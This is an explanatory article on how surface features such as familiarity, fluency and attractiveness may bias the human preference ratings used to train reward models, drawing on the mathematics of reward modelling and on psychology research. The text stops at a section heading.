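# Surface attractiveness and familiarity as confounds in human preference ratings for reward modelling

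## How do human choices become a reward, and what would count as a confound?

Developers of language models and image generators use human preference ratings to train for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, clarity or taste. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any output a single score predicting what raters would pick. They then train the main model to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

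Reward modelling works only to the extent that people's choices follow quality, meaning what the developers want the ratings to measure. People may also pick an answer because it reads smoothly, looks tidy or sounds familiar. Psychologists have studied for decades how people like familiar things and credit attractive ones with other virtues. Such wording, layout and looks are surface features, which a writer could change without changing the output's substance. If these features sway raters, the reward model can learn to reward them along with quality, and training will then push the main model to produce more of them.

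### From the rater's screen to a label

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. Answer A gives four numbered steps, and Answer B gives the same four steps in a paragraph. A rater sees both side by side and has to choose one.

The interface determines what else the rater sees. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which the rater converses with the model, must choose between two candidate replies, and can add notes. Arena, a public site where users compare models by voting, has also offered a tie option. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures for each prompt, and the user's selection becomes training data.

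Many forms also ask how much better the preferred answer is. A common scale has five points, with a tie in the middle; Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers usually reduce the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards most of this detail. Meta kept some of it for Llama 2 by training the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the rater's preference was strong, but dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, according to Lambert in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book.

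The kettle comparison is stored as a prompt, two answers and a mark beside A. The mark records that the rater preferred A to B, but not why, and both answers could be wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats the missing reason as a basic weakness of the method, since the training target contains only the verdict and not which dimensions of the answers decided it. Outsiders can seldom inspect this stage. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model's makers have released their full human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it. The balance between human and AI-generated labels in the latest models is also unknown.

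### From labels to a score

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952:

P(A chosen) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

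*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the curve from choice theory, assuming that the rater perceives each answer's score plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. These errors can account for carelessness and moods, which scatter choices in both directions, but not for a bias that all raters share. According to *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), the standard method treats every comparison as a noisy but unbiased measurement of the gap in quality.

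To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add one final layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. For each preference pair they compute both scores and then the loss:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, typically in a single pass through the data, because further passes risk fitting the quirks of individual pairs.

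*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the average loss in this procedure equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the probabilities with which raters choose one output over another and the probabilities the reward model predicts. Minimising the loss therefore brings the model's predictions as close as possible to the raters' choice probabilities. The match is exact if a single score per output can express those probabilities, which is impossible when, for example, raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The calculation does not include the raters' reasons for their choices.

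### What happens to the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the main model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune the main model on those winners, which they call rejection sampling. In reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the main model towards answers that score well, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, so a small β lets the reward dominate. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the same equation to compute a score from the main model's own probabilities, and fits those probabilities to the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. A bias in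 the preference pairs can reach the main model through any of these methods.

### Quality plus a surface term

To write such a lean down, split the score on which a rater acts into two parts:

rater's score = q + b·s

The first part, q, is quality. The second is the surface term: s is 1 if the answer has the surface feature and 0 if it does not, and b is what the feature is worth to the rater. Ferrara and colleagues use this form for human annotators, with a separate b for each person. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, it gives:

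P(A chosen) = σ((q_A − q_B) + b(s_A − s_B))

Suppose people would descale the kettle equally well from either answer, so that q_A = q_B, but raters favour A by b = 0.5 because they like the look of its numbered list. Then P(A chosen) = σ(0.5), or 62%. Few datasets have enough votes on a single pair to show such a figure. In MultiPref, a public corpus, four annotators judged each comparison. The preference shows up across thousands of pairs in which only one answer has a list, and a reward model trained on the text of those pairs can pick up the pattern.

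A and B are equal in quality, but a reward model that scores them equally has an average loss of 0.693 on pairs like this. Scoring A higher by 0.5 gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.663. Training therefore moves the reward model away from the correct judgement of quality and towards the raters' taste.

If raters were instead indifferent to lists and A really were better by 0.5, they would again choose A 62% of the time. The loss at every possible gap would be the same as before, and so would the minimum. The same algebra holds for any number of answers, because adding c to the quality of every answer that has a list and subtracting c from b leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can reveal how raters differ in their taste for a feature, provided their comparisons overlap enough, but not the taste they share. The algebra also applies when language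 models do the judging. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, checked it on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that moving credit between quality and the surface term did not change the fit to the data. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Optimisation can greatly amplify a preference of 62% to 38%. If a best-of-n system has a hundred candidates of equal quality and half of them are lists, the reward model trained above will rank a list first every time. Under reinforcement learning, the odds of a list over the same answer without one rise by a factor of e^(0.5/β), or about 148 when β is 0.1. That is the theoretical optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Even so, when Ferrara and colleagues simulated annotators with an average lean of about 1.0 towards answers signed with certain names, ordinary DPO raised a model's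 probability of the favoured kind of signature from 0.5 to 0.96.

### Three ways to reach 62 per cent

Writers on reward models use "confound", "bias" and "spurious feature" loosely, for at least three situations. Each of these situations can produce the same vote on the kettle answers, so that example can illustrate them all.

In the example above, the list sways raters without changing quality, since following the paragraph would get their kettle just as clean. Here q_A − q_B is zero and b is 0.5, so a developer who removed the list's influence from the reward would lose nothing of value. Concerns about familiar phrasing and attractive presentation are mostly of this kind.

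A feature can also merely accompany quality. Suppose that raters don't care about lists and choose A because B leaves out the step of rinsing the kettle, and that this pattern runs through the dataset because the stronger of the two models that wrote the answers also tends to write in lists. The raters have made no mistake. A reward model that could measure quality perfectly would have no use for the list either, but a numbered list is far easier to detect than a missing step. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that come to exploit surface cues because those cues predict the chosen answer in the training data. The harm comes later, when the main model starts formatting wrong instructions as lists.

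In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a simplified model trained with DPO can learn to favour a surface feature, even though the raters' preferences are assumed to depend only on substance. Chosen answers may have more of the feature on average, so that it predicts the winner directly. Or differences in the feature may be correlated with differences in substance, which gives the feature some of the same predictive power. Both are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't fix the problem.

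This is the situation closest to what statisticians mean by confounding, in which a common cause makes two things move together. In the kettle case, the common cause is the skill of the model that wrote the answer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines another example, in which people judge answers to their own prompts. What a user wants can then be linked to the type of prompt the user sends, and the link is removed only if the experimenters randomise prompt types.

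Finally, the list may itself make A better, in which case statisticians would call it a mediator. Both answers contain all four steps, but a reader at the sink loses her place in the paragraph and skips the rinse, which she doesn't do with the numbered list. A really is better by 0.5, the raters are right to prefer it, and removing the list would make the answer worse.

Much of the literature doesn't allow for this last possibility. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for example, divides what a reward model reads into factors that determine the true reward and factors that don't, and gives response length as an example of the second group. Extra length is often padding, but it can also be a sentence the reader needed. Xu and colleagues found that a correction that assumes quality and the surface feature are unrelated helped on LLMBar, which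 pits attractive but worse answers against better ones. The same correction did damage on SummEval and Nectar, where it removed real quality along with the supposed bias.

A single feature can affect the reward in all of these ways at once. The list might raise the reward by 0.2 because it makes the response clearer, 0.2 because it looks good, and 0.1 because it tends to appear with other features that raters prefer. The last two contributions are confounds, while the first is part of what the developers wanted the rating to measure. Whether data can separate these contributions is a harder question, and votes on ordinary pairs are not enough to answer it.

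Votes also can't settle which features count as part of quality. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that developers turn to preferences when there is no correct answer to check against, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. A pleasing sound is part of what makes a poem good. Ferrara and colleagues reach a similar view from the mathematics. They describe how far a trained model should favour a feature as a normative decision, which the labels do not determine. Someone who asks an image generator for desktop wallpaper wants a beautiful picture, so a rater who votes for beauty is judging the right thing. If the request was for a diagram of a heart valve, the same vote may reward the prettier of two drawings even though its valve opens the wrong way.

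## What does psychology say about familiarity and attractiveness?

Ordinary votes can't separate a rater's taste for a surface feature from the feature's contribution to quality, but an experimenter can do so by changing only that feature. Psychologists have done this with familiarity since the 1960s and with attractiveness since the 1970s. The familiarity experiments often used stimuli with hardly any quality to judge, such as invented words. Both sets of experiments give a rough idea of how large the surface term b can get and when it disappears.

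### Liking what one has met before

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that seeing or hearing a stimulus repeatedly is enough to make a person like it more, even if nothing pleasant or informative comes with it. This is called the mere-exposure effect. In his first experiment, 72 people saw nonsense words such as "lokanta" and "zabulon" on cards, for about two seconds at a time, while the experimenter pronounced each word and the participant repeated it. Two words appeared 25 times each, others appeared ten times, five times, twice or once, and two never appeared. Zajonc changed which words appeared at each frequency from one group of participants to the next, so that a word's pleasant sound could not by itself produce the result. He then told the participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale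 from 0 to 6, how good or bad each word's meaning was.

Zajonc ran the experiment again with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at, because repetition might have made the words easier to say. In a third version, he showed participants yearbook photographs of male students and asked how much they might like each man.

| Stimulus | Average rating, never shown | Average rating, shown 25 times | Stimuli rated higher when shown often |
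|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

Twenty-five showings, totalling fifty seconds, thus raised ratings by about one point, from slightly below the middle of the scale to slightly above it.

Liking rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. For someone who has already seen a word a thousand times, ten more exposures would add less than half a per cent as much liking as going from one exposure to ten.

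People like common words better than rare ones, but that evidence is harder to interpret. Zajonc compared how often 555 adjectives that describe people appear in print with how much students said they would like a person described by each one. The correlation between liking and log frequency was 0.83. He conceded that the causation may run the other way, since people may write more about what they like. Frincke and Johnson, whose work he cites, made a tighter comparison by asking people to pick the more pleasant word from pairs of homophones. The participants picked the more frequent word in 1,836 of 3,132 choices, or 59%. The words in each pair still differ in meaning, so the preference can't all be attributed to familiarity.

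Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, pooled the roughly 200 studies from the next twenty years and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. If the ratings of repeated and new stimuli follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly drawn rating of a repeated stimulus is higher than one of a new stimulus about 65% of the time. This is a moderate effect, averaged over many kinds of stimuli and procedures.

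It also doesn't keep growing. Bornstein described an inverted U, in which liking climbs to a peak and then falls as boredom sets in. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, tested this shape on 268 curves from 81 articles. According to *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of music listening, they fitted each curve with a quadratic, which we can write as

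liking = c₀ + c₁n − c₂n²

where n is the number of exposures. Both c₁ and c₂ came out positive, which puts the peak at n = c₁ / 2c₂. The fit needs some care, because a curve that only levels off, like Zajonc's logarithm, also produces a positive c₂. There is other evidence of a real decline, however. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment on exposure to fictitious political candidates, cites earlier work in which about ten presentations reliably raised liking, while thirty or more reversed the effect for certain kinds of stimuli.

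The effect of repetition also depends on attention. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner played music to people who were either concentrating on it or occupied with another task. The distracted listeners liked pieces more the more often they had heard them. Among listeners who concentrated, liking for the most realistic music rose with repetition and then fell. Montoya and colleagues found this rise and fall for visual stimuli but not for sounds in general, so people may tire of music only when they pay attention to it and it is fairly rich.

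Repeated exposure increases liking most when people start out roughly neutral. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had participants smell the same odours in several sessions. All the odours became more familiar. The neutral and mildly pleasant ones also became more pleasant, but the unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not. *The effects of exposure to attractive and unattractive infant faces* reports that liking for unattractive infant faces fell over 25 showings.

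Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with about 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 neutral faces a varying number of times, then rated those and 24 new ones from 1 to 5 for how much they would like the person. The number of showings made no difference to the ratings in any experiment, for either age group. Participants did like younger faces better, which suggests that the ratings were sensitive enough to pick up a preference. Chow's team suggested that people may hesitate to say they dislike a stranger from a photograph, or that the effect of familiarity on liking may be one of those that shrink as researchers test wider populations. Zajonc also found the weakest effect with faces, so these results cast more doubt on the effect for faces than for words or patterns.

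### Why would repetition please anyone?

Zajonc's own explanation was that people are wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad happens. He measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while people watched nonsense words. The response to a word shrank with each showing and levelled off after seven or eight. On this account, people seem to like a word more as they see it again partly because it makes them less uneasy.

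The main rival account appeals to processing fluency, the ease with which a person perceives, reads or understands something. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, argue that ease is itself mildly pleasant and that people attribute this pleasure to the object. Repetition makes an object easier to process, but so do symmetry, strong contrast and being a typical example of a kind. In earlier experiments, the same researchers had found that people judged simple shapes to be prettier when the shapes stood out more clearly from the background, though nobody had shown them those shapes before. Zajonc's data contain a hint of the same effect. He asked 22 people how easy his nonsense words were to pronounce, and the original participants had tended to guess better meanings for the easier words (a correlation of 0.46).

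Which of these accounts is right matters for reward models. If repetition increases liking by reducing unease, surface features affect ratings only when the output resembles something the rater has seen before. If the cause is fluency, short sentences and clear headings could raise ratings even from someone who has never seen a chatbot.

Fluency theorists add that ease increases liking only when people misread its source. Someone who realises that a picture feels easy because it has just been on the screen should discount the feeling. Consistent with this, *When twice is better than once* found that participants liked items more after two showings separated by other items, but not after two showings in a row, perhaps because people expect an immediate repeat to feel easy. The same reasoning predicts the largest effects when people don't notice the exposures, and studies with very brief flashes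 seemed to confirm it. But *Exposure Is Not Enough* points out that the unnoticed exposures in those studies were also shorter, and short exposures produce stronger effects anyway. When the durations were equal, liking rose only for stimuli people had been aware of.

Zajonc (2001) argued that neither perceptual fluency nor recognition memory could explain the mere exposure effect. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, attribute it to salience, or how much a stimulus stands out from those around it. They first compared older experiments in which people had seen a Chinese character nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking was 0.77 when the other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when they appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when they appeared 243 times. Because those figures come from different experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven then separately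 varied how often a stimulus was shown and how often it was shown relative to the others. Showing a stimulus more often than the others raised liking, but the absolute number of showings had no significant effect.

Bornstein had similarly found a moderate effect when many stimuli appeared in one presentation and no significant effect when each appeared alone. Montoya and colleagues, however, found the inverted U under both arrangements. They concluded that none of the existing models adequately explains the data, so the cause of repetition's effect on liking is much less well established than the effect itself.

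### From easy to true

Raters also have to judge whether an answer is correct, and repetition makes statements seem more likely to be true, which is known as the illusory truth effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate 60 plausible statements, some true and some false, in each of three sessions held two weeks apart. Students rated their confidence that each statement was true on a seven-point scale, and 20 of the statements appeared in every session. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7, with increases for both true and false ones, while ratings of new statements stayed the same.

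Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The Truth About the Truth*, combined 51 studies of the truth effect, in which repeated statements seem truer. Repeated statements were rated about 0.4 standard deviations truer than when first seen, and about 0.5 truer than new statements in the same session. The larger difference in direct comparison resembles Mrkva and Van Boven's finding about liking, and it suggests that people notice ease of processing mostly by contrast.

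Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition made people more inclined to believe false statements even when a separate test showed that they knew the right answer. Ease of reading can have a similar effect without repetition. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people sentences such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read sentences true more often.

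Results like these suggested that difficulty makes people think harder, but a well-known finding that supported this idea did not replicate. *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) gave 40 students three trick arithmetic problems in either a clear or a hard-to-read font. 90% of the students with the clear font got at least one problem wrong, compared with 35% of those with the hard-to-read font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read fonts made people slightly slower but had no effect on the number of correct answers. It also looked for a benefit among people of higher or lower ability and in different settings, and found none.

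So a developer can't expect more careful labels from making outputs unpleasant to read. The failed replications don't undermine the illusory truth effect, though, because they tested whether people reason better, while Dechêne's team measured what people believe.

Psychologists disagree about whether relying on fluency is a mistake in the first place. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that it often isn't. Most of the statements people hear in daily life are true, so a claim that feels easy because it has come up before is more likely to be true than one that doesn't. Bayes' rule shows what the argument needs:

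odds of truth, given ease = prior odds of truth × P(easy | true) / P(easy | false)

Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and 60% of the true claims feel easy to process but only 40% of the false ones do. The ratio of these two rates is 1.5. If a claim feels easy and a person knows nothing else about it, they should put its chance of being true at 60%. If false claims felt easy as often as true ones, the ratio would be 1 and the feeling would not help the person judge whether a claim is true.

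People seem to learn this ratio from experience. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained participants, with feedback, on statements where the easy-to-process ones tended to be false. Afterwards, the participants judged easy statements to be less true. This supports Reber and Unkelbach's view of fluency as a learned cue and shows how much the cue depends on where the statements come from. A person who writes fluently about kidney disease has usually read something about it, but a language model can write correct and incorrect paragraphs on the subject with equal polish. That pushes the ratio towards 1, so a rater whose habits come from books and newspapers will trust the polish too much. In the terms used for the kettle answers, fluency ordinarily accompanies quality, but it merely sways the rater once people or models can produce it without the knowledge that used to go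 with it.

### Attractive people and attractive machines

Research on the attractiveness halo, like research on mere exposure, began with a striking result that later work narrowed. In *What Is Beautiful Is Good*, Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972) gave each of 60 students photographs of three people, one attractive, one average and one unattractive. The students expected the attractive people to have more desirable personalities, better jobs and happier marriages, but not to be better parents.

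Later experiments found similar exceptions. Eagly, Ashmore and colleagues (1991) reviewed these experiments in *What Is Beautiful Is Good, But…* and found a moderate average effect that varied widely between traits. Attractiveness most affected judgements of social competence, such as being outgoing and popular. It had a smaller effect on judgements of intellectual competence and almost none on judgements of integrity and concern for others. The effect was also weaker when participants had information about the person beyond a photograph.

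Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000) ran 11 meta-analyses in *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* They found that people agreed on who is attractive, both within and across cultures, and that they judged and treated attractive people better, even those they knew. But attractive people also behaved somewhat better and had more positive traits, possibly because others had treated them well all their lives. Studies that compare photographs of different people therefore can't fully separate the halo effect from real differences between those people.

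Phone beauty filters get around this problem by letting researchers compare a face with a more attractive version of itself. In *What Is Beautiful Is Still Good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied one to photographs of 462 people and collected ratings from 2,748 participants. The same person was rated as more attractive, intelligent and trustworthy with the filter on. Only the person's appearance in the photograph had changed, so this is a surface effect in the strict sense. The rise in trustworthiness ratings seems at odds with what Eagly's team found for integrity, although asking whether someone looks trustworthy at a glance is different from asking whether they have integrity. The halo was also weaker among the filtered faces. Once everybody looked good, differences in looks had less effect on the other ratings.

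The best-known experiment on objects is reported in *What Is Beautiful Is Usable* (Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar, 2000). Participants used a simulated cash machine, and the experiment varied both how attractive the screen layout was and how well the machine worked. Before using it, participants thought the better-looking layouts would be easier to use, and they still thought so afterwards. The machine's actual usability made no significant difference to their judgement after use.

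Experience can correct a first impression when a fault is severe and the user runs into it. *Is Beautiful Really Usable?* (Tuch, Roth and colleagues, 2012) tested an online shop whose poor version was seriously awkward to use. The shop's looks then had no effect on how usable people found it, and the frustrated users rated its looks lower. Experience seemed to do little to correct first impressions of Tractinsky's cash machine, probably because the machine didn't annoy people enough.

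### How much of this applies to rating model outputs?

Most halo experiments are about people, so they apply more directly to generated portraits than to texts, which make up most of the outputs that raters compare. For texts, the interface studies are a closer precedent. They suggest that a tidy layout could make an answer seem more useful than it is, chiefly when the rater doesn't try to use it. A rater who only reads the descaling instructions is in the position of Tractinsky's participants before they touched the machine, and may overlook a missing step that they would notice while descaling a kettle. An answer also contains far more information about its own quality than a portrait does about its sitter's honesty, and Eagly's review suggests that such information weakens a halo. It may do so less for a tired annotator who reads only the first two lines.

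The findings on familiarity are harder to apply to preference ratings. A participant in an exposure experiment sees the same word or shape repeatedly, whereas a rater usually sees an answer once. Any familiarity must therefore come from the answer's style, such as its polite opening, the order of its points or its stock phrases. Zajonc asked whether liking spreads from a repeated stimulus to similar ones, but left the question open. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, also warn that much of the research used meaningless stimuli, which rule out earlier exposure but have little in common with online content.

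They describe one experiment that comes closer. It concerned proportion, a formal property that many different objects can share, much as many answers can share a layout. The experimenter showed people pictures of plausible but fictitious products in various proportions and asked how attractive the proportions were. Each additional exposure raised the rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

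Familiarity with a sentence construction also seems to make sentences of that type sound slightly better, but it doesn't make an awkward construction sound good. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, participants repeatedly judged how acceptable sentences of certain types sounded. Ratings rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale early on and then stayed flat, well short of the top.

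The half-point effect in an experiment may understate or overstate the effect on raters, who have decades of reading behind them. Under the logarithmic rule, one more encounter with a common phrase should make practically no difference. But a rater may have met one style ten thousand times and another a hundred times. That is a hundredfold difference, compared with a 25-fold difference between one exposure and 25 in Zajonc's experiments. If the rule held over that range, the difference in liking would be considerable. Zajonc doubted that the rule held that far, and thought the effect might vanish for very familiar things.

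The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Paid annotators may read hundreds of answers from the same few models attentively, which is closer to Szpunar's concentrated listening than to hearing music in the background. They could like a model's pet phrases in the first week and find them irritating by the tenth. A user who votes once a month would never see the phrases often enough to tire of them. The same feature could then have a positive b for users and a negative b for annotators, and a reward model trained on both groups would learn some average of the two.

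Showing raters two answers side by side probably increases the influence of familiarity. Work on relative exposure and on repeated statements suggests that ease matters mostly by contrast. If so, familiarity should have the most influence when a rater sees a conventional answer next to an unusual one. However, participants in these experiments didn't choose between two long texts, and experimenters can't easily change what an adult has already read. Research on preference data therefore has to use a proxy such as typicality, which is how probable a text is under a language model not trained on preferences.

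## Do raters prefer familiar text?

Researchers measure how typical a text is with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Such a model gives "Fill the kettle with water and vinegar" a much higher probability than "Let vinegar and water the kettle occupy". Its probabilities indicate typicality because its training data cover so much published writing. Researchers can then check whether raters choose the more typical of two answers.

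Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Verbalized Sampling* to explain mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's output after its developers train it to be helpful. A chatbot asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee tends to tell much the same one, while a base model varies more. Earlier work mostly blamed the training algorithms, but Zhang and colleagues point to the preference data instead. In their view, people like what is familiar and easy to process, as in the mere-exposure effect, so raters favour conventional text and training on their ratings makes the model's output repetitive.

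### How typicality predicts ratings

The paper writes the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r_true is how well the response does its task, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model gives the response, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. As in the kettle example, quality is separate from a surface term, which here is typicality instead of the numbered list. If α is positive, raters will tend to choose the more probable of two equally good responses.

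To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored individual responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score. They computed each response's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5. Averaging keeps a long response from counting as improbable just because it has more tokens. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry regression to see how well the difference between the two responses' averages predicted which had the higher helpfulness score. They also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

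| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation of typicality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 |
| GLM-4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 |

An odds ratio of 1.42 means that a response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair has a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score. These figures imply that one standard deviation in the matched pairs is a gap of about 0.6 in average log-probability, so the tokens of one response are typically about 1.8 times as probable as those of the other. The full set has a smaller α but a larger odds ratio because the responses in each pair differ about twice as much in typicality.

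Zhang and colleagues also examined four other preference datasets, most of which lack separate scores for correctness and helpfulness. They counted how often the preferred response was also the more probable one, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset and five smaller base models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The margin of error at this sample size is about two percentage points, so the lowest rate could be due to chance, but most are clearly above half. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the labels came from GPT-4 rather than from people, so the preference for probable text seems to extend to language models acting as judges.

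### Is it familiarity?

Raters could prefer probable text for reasons other than familiarity. The base model computes the probability of a response given the prompt, so an answer that stays on topic gets a higher probability than one that doesn't. Garbled sentences, contradictions and wrong words all lower the probability. Raters are right to mark a response down for these faults.

Matching on correctness removes only some of these differences. Suppose two sets of descaling instructions are both correct, but one digresses into the history of kettles. The one with the digression could receive the same correctness score but a lower helpfulness score and a lower probability. The regression would then attribute a preference for relevance to typicality.

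Other surface features can contribute to α. In a numbered list, "2." is almost certain to follow the first item, so lists contain some very predictable tokens. Since the regression doesn't include formatting or length, raters' preference for lists could be measured as a preference for typical wording.

Matching can also hide some of the bias. The correctness scores are human judgements, and fluent statements tend to seem truer. If raters score typical responses as more correct than they are, then the more typical response in a pair with equal scores may be slightly less correct. The helpfulness ratings would then favour it despite its faults, and α would understate the bias. So the estimates could be too high or too low, depending on which problem is larger.

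The counts from the other datasets also don't settle whether raters prefer familiar text. They don't control for correctness, so better responses could be more probable because they contain fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger base models generally agreed with the raters more often. This could be because larger models estimate familiarity more accurately, or because they are better at detecting sentences that don't make sense.

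The text a base model was trained on also differs from the text a rater has read. A nurse in Manila and a law student in Leeds read different things, but the measure gives each response the same typicality for both. It can therefore show that raters tend to choose text that is common in general, but not that they choose text that is common in their own reading.

### From a preference to a single joke

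Whatever the reason for it, a preference for probable text could narrow the output of a model trained on the ratings. With a drift penalty of strength β, the ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), so the typicality term contributes a factor of

e^((α/β) log π_ref) = π_ref^(α/β)

The noise is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This leaves

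π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(x, y)/β)

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the base model tells the first twice as often as the second. If α is 0, the exponent is 1 and the trained model keeps the ratio at 2 to 1. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the ratio becomes 2⁶, or 64 to 1. With the same exponent, a ratio of 4 to 1 between equally good jokes becomes 4,096 to 1. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. As the exponent grows, the model gets closer to telling only the joke that the base model was most likely to tell.

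The derivation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' taste exactly and that training reaches the theoretical optimum. It also uses the same model to measure typicality and to start training. In practice, developers usually fine-tune the base model on example answers first, so preference training starts from different probabilities than the base model's.

The jokes also have to be equally good. Zhang and colleagues note that approximate equality is enough, but when β is small, even a slight difference in quality matters. In the example, the 64-to-1 advantage would disappear if the second joke were better by just 0.42, a margin at which raters with no typicality bias would prefer it only 60% of the time. If raters had no typicality bias but found the first joke better by 0.35, the ratio would also be 64 to 1. A model that always tells the same joke may therefore have learned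 from raters who like conventional jokes, or from raters who thought this one was slightly funnier.

The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, the average is a twentieth of the total, so a per-token α of 0.5 corresponds to 0.025 for the whole joke. The exponent then falls from 6 to 1.25, and the ratio falls from 64:1 to about 2.4:1. For two responses of 100 tokens, the exponent is only 1.05. A smaller β would make the effect stronger. At 0.01, the exponent for 100 tokens would be 1.5. But with β at 0.1, a bias of the size found in HelpSteer would strongly narrow the distribution of one-word answers and hardly affect that of stories.

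*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a prompt that restores some of the lost variety. The user asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one joke. A collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to this one is a range of jokes. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a US state, ordinary prompting kept producing California and Texas, while the new prompt gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large body of training text.

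However, these results don't show that raters caused the collapse. The paper's proof that the prompt can work assumes a model that has already collapsed, so it would apply whatever had made the model repeat itself.

### Other reasons for narrow output

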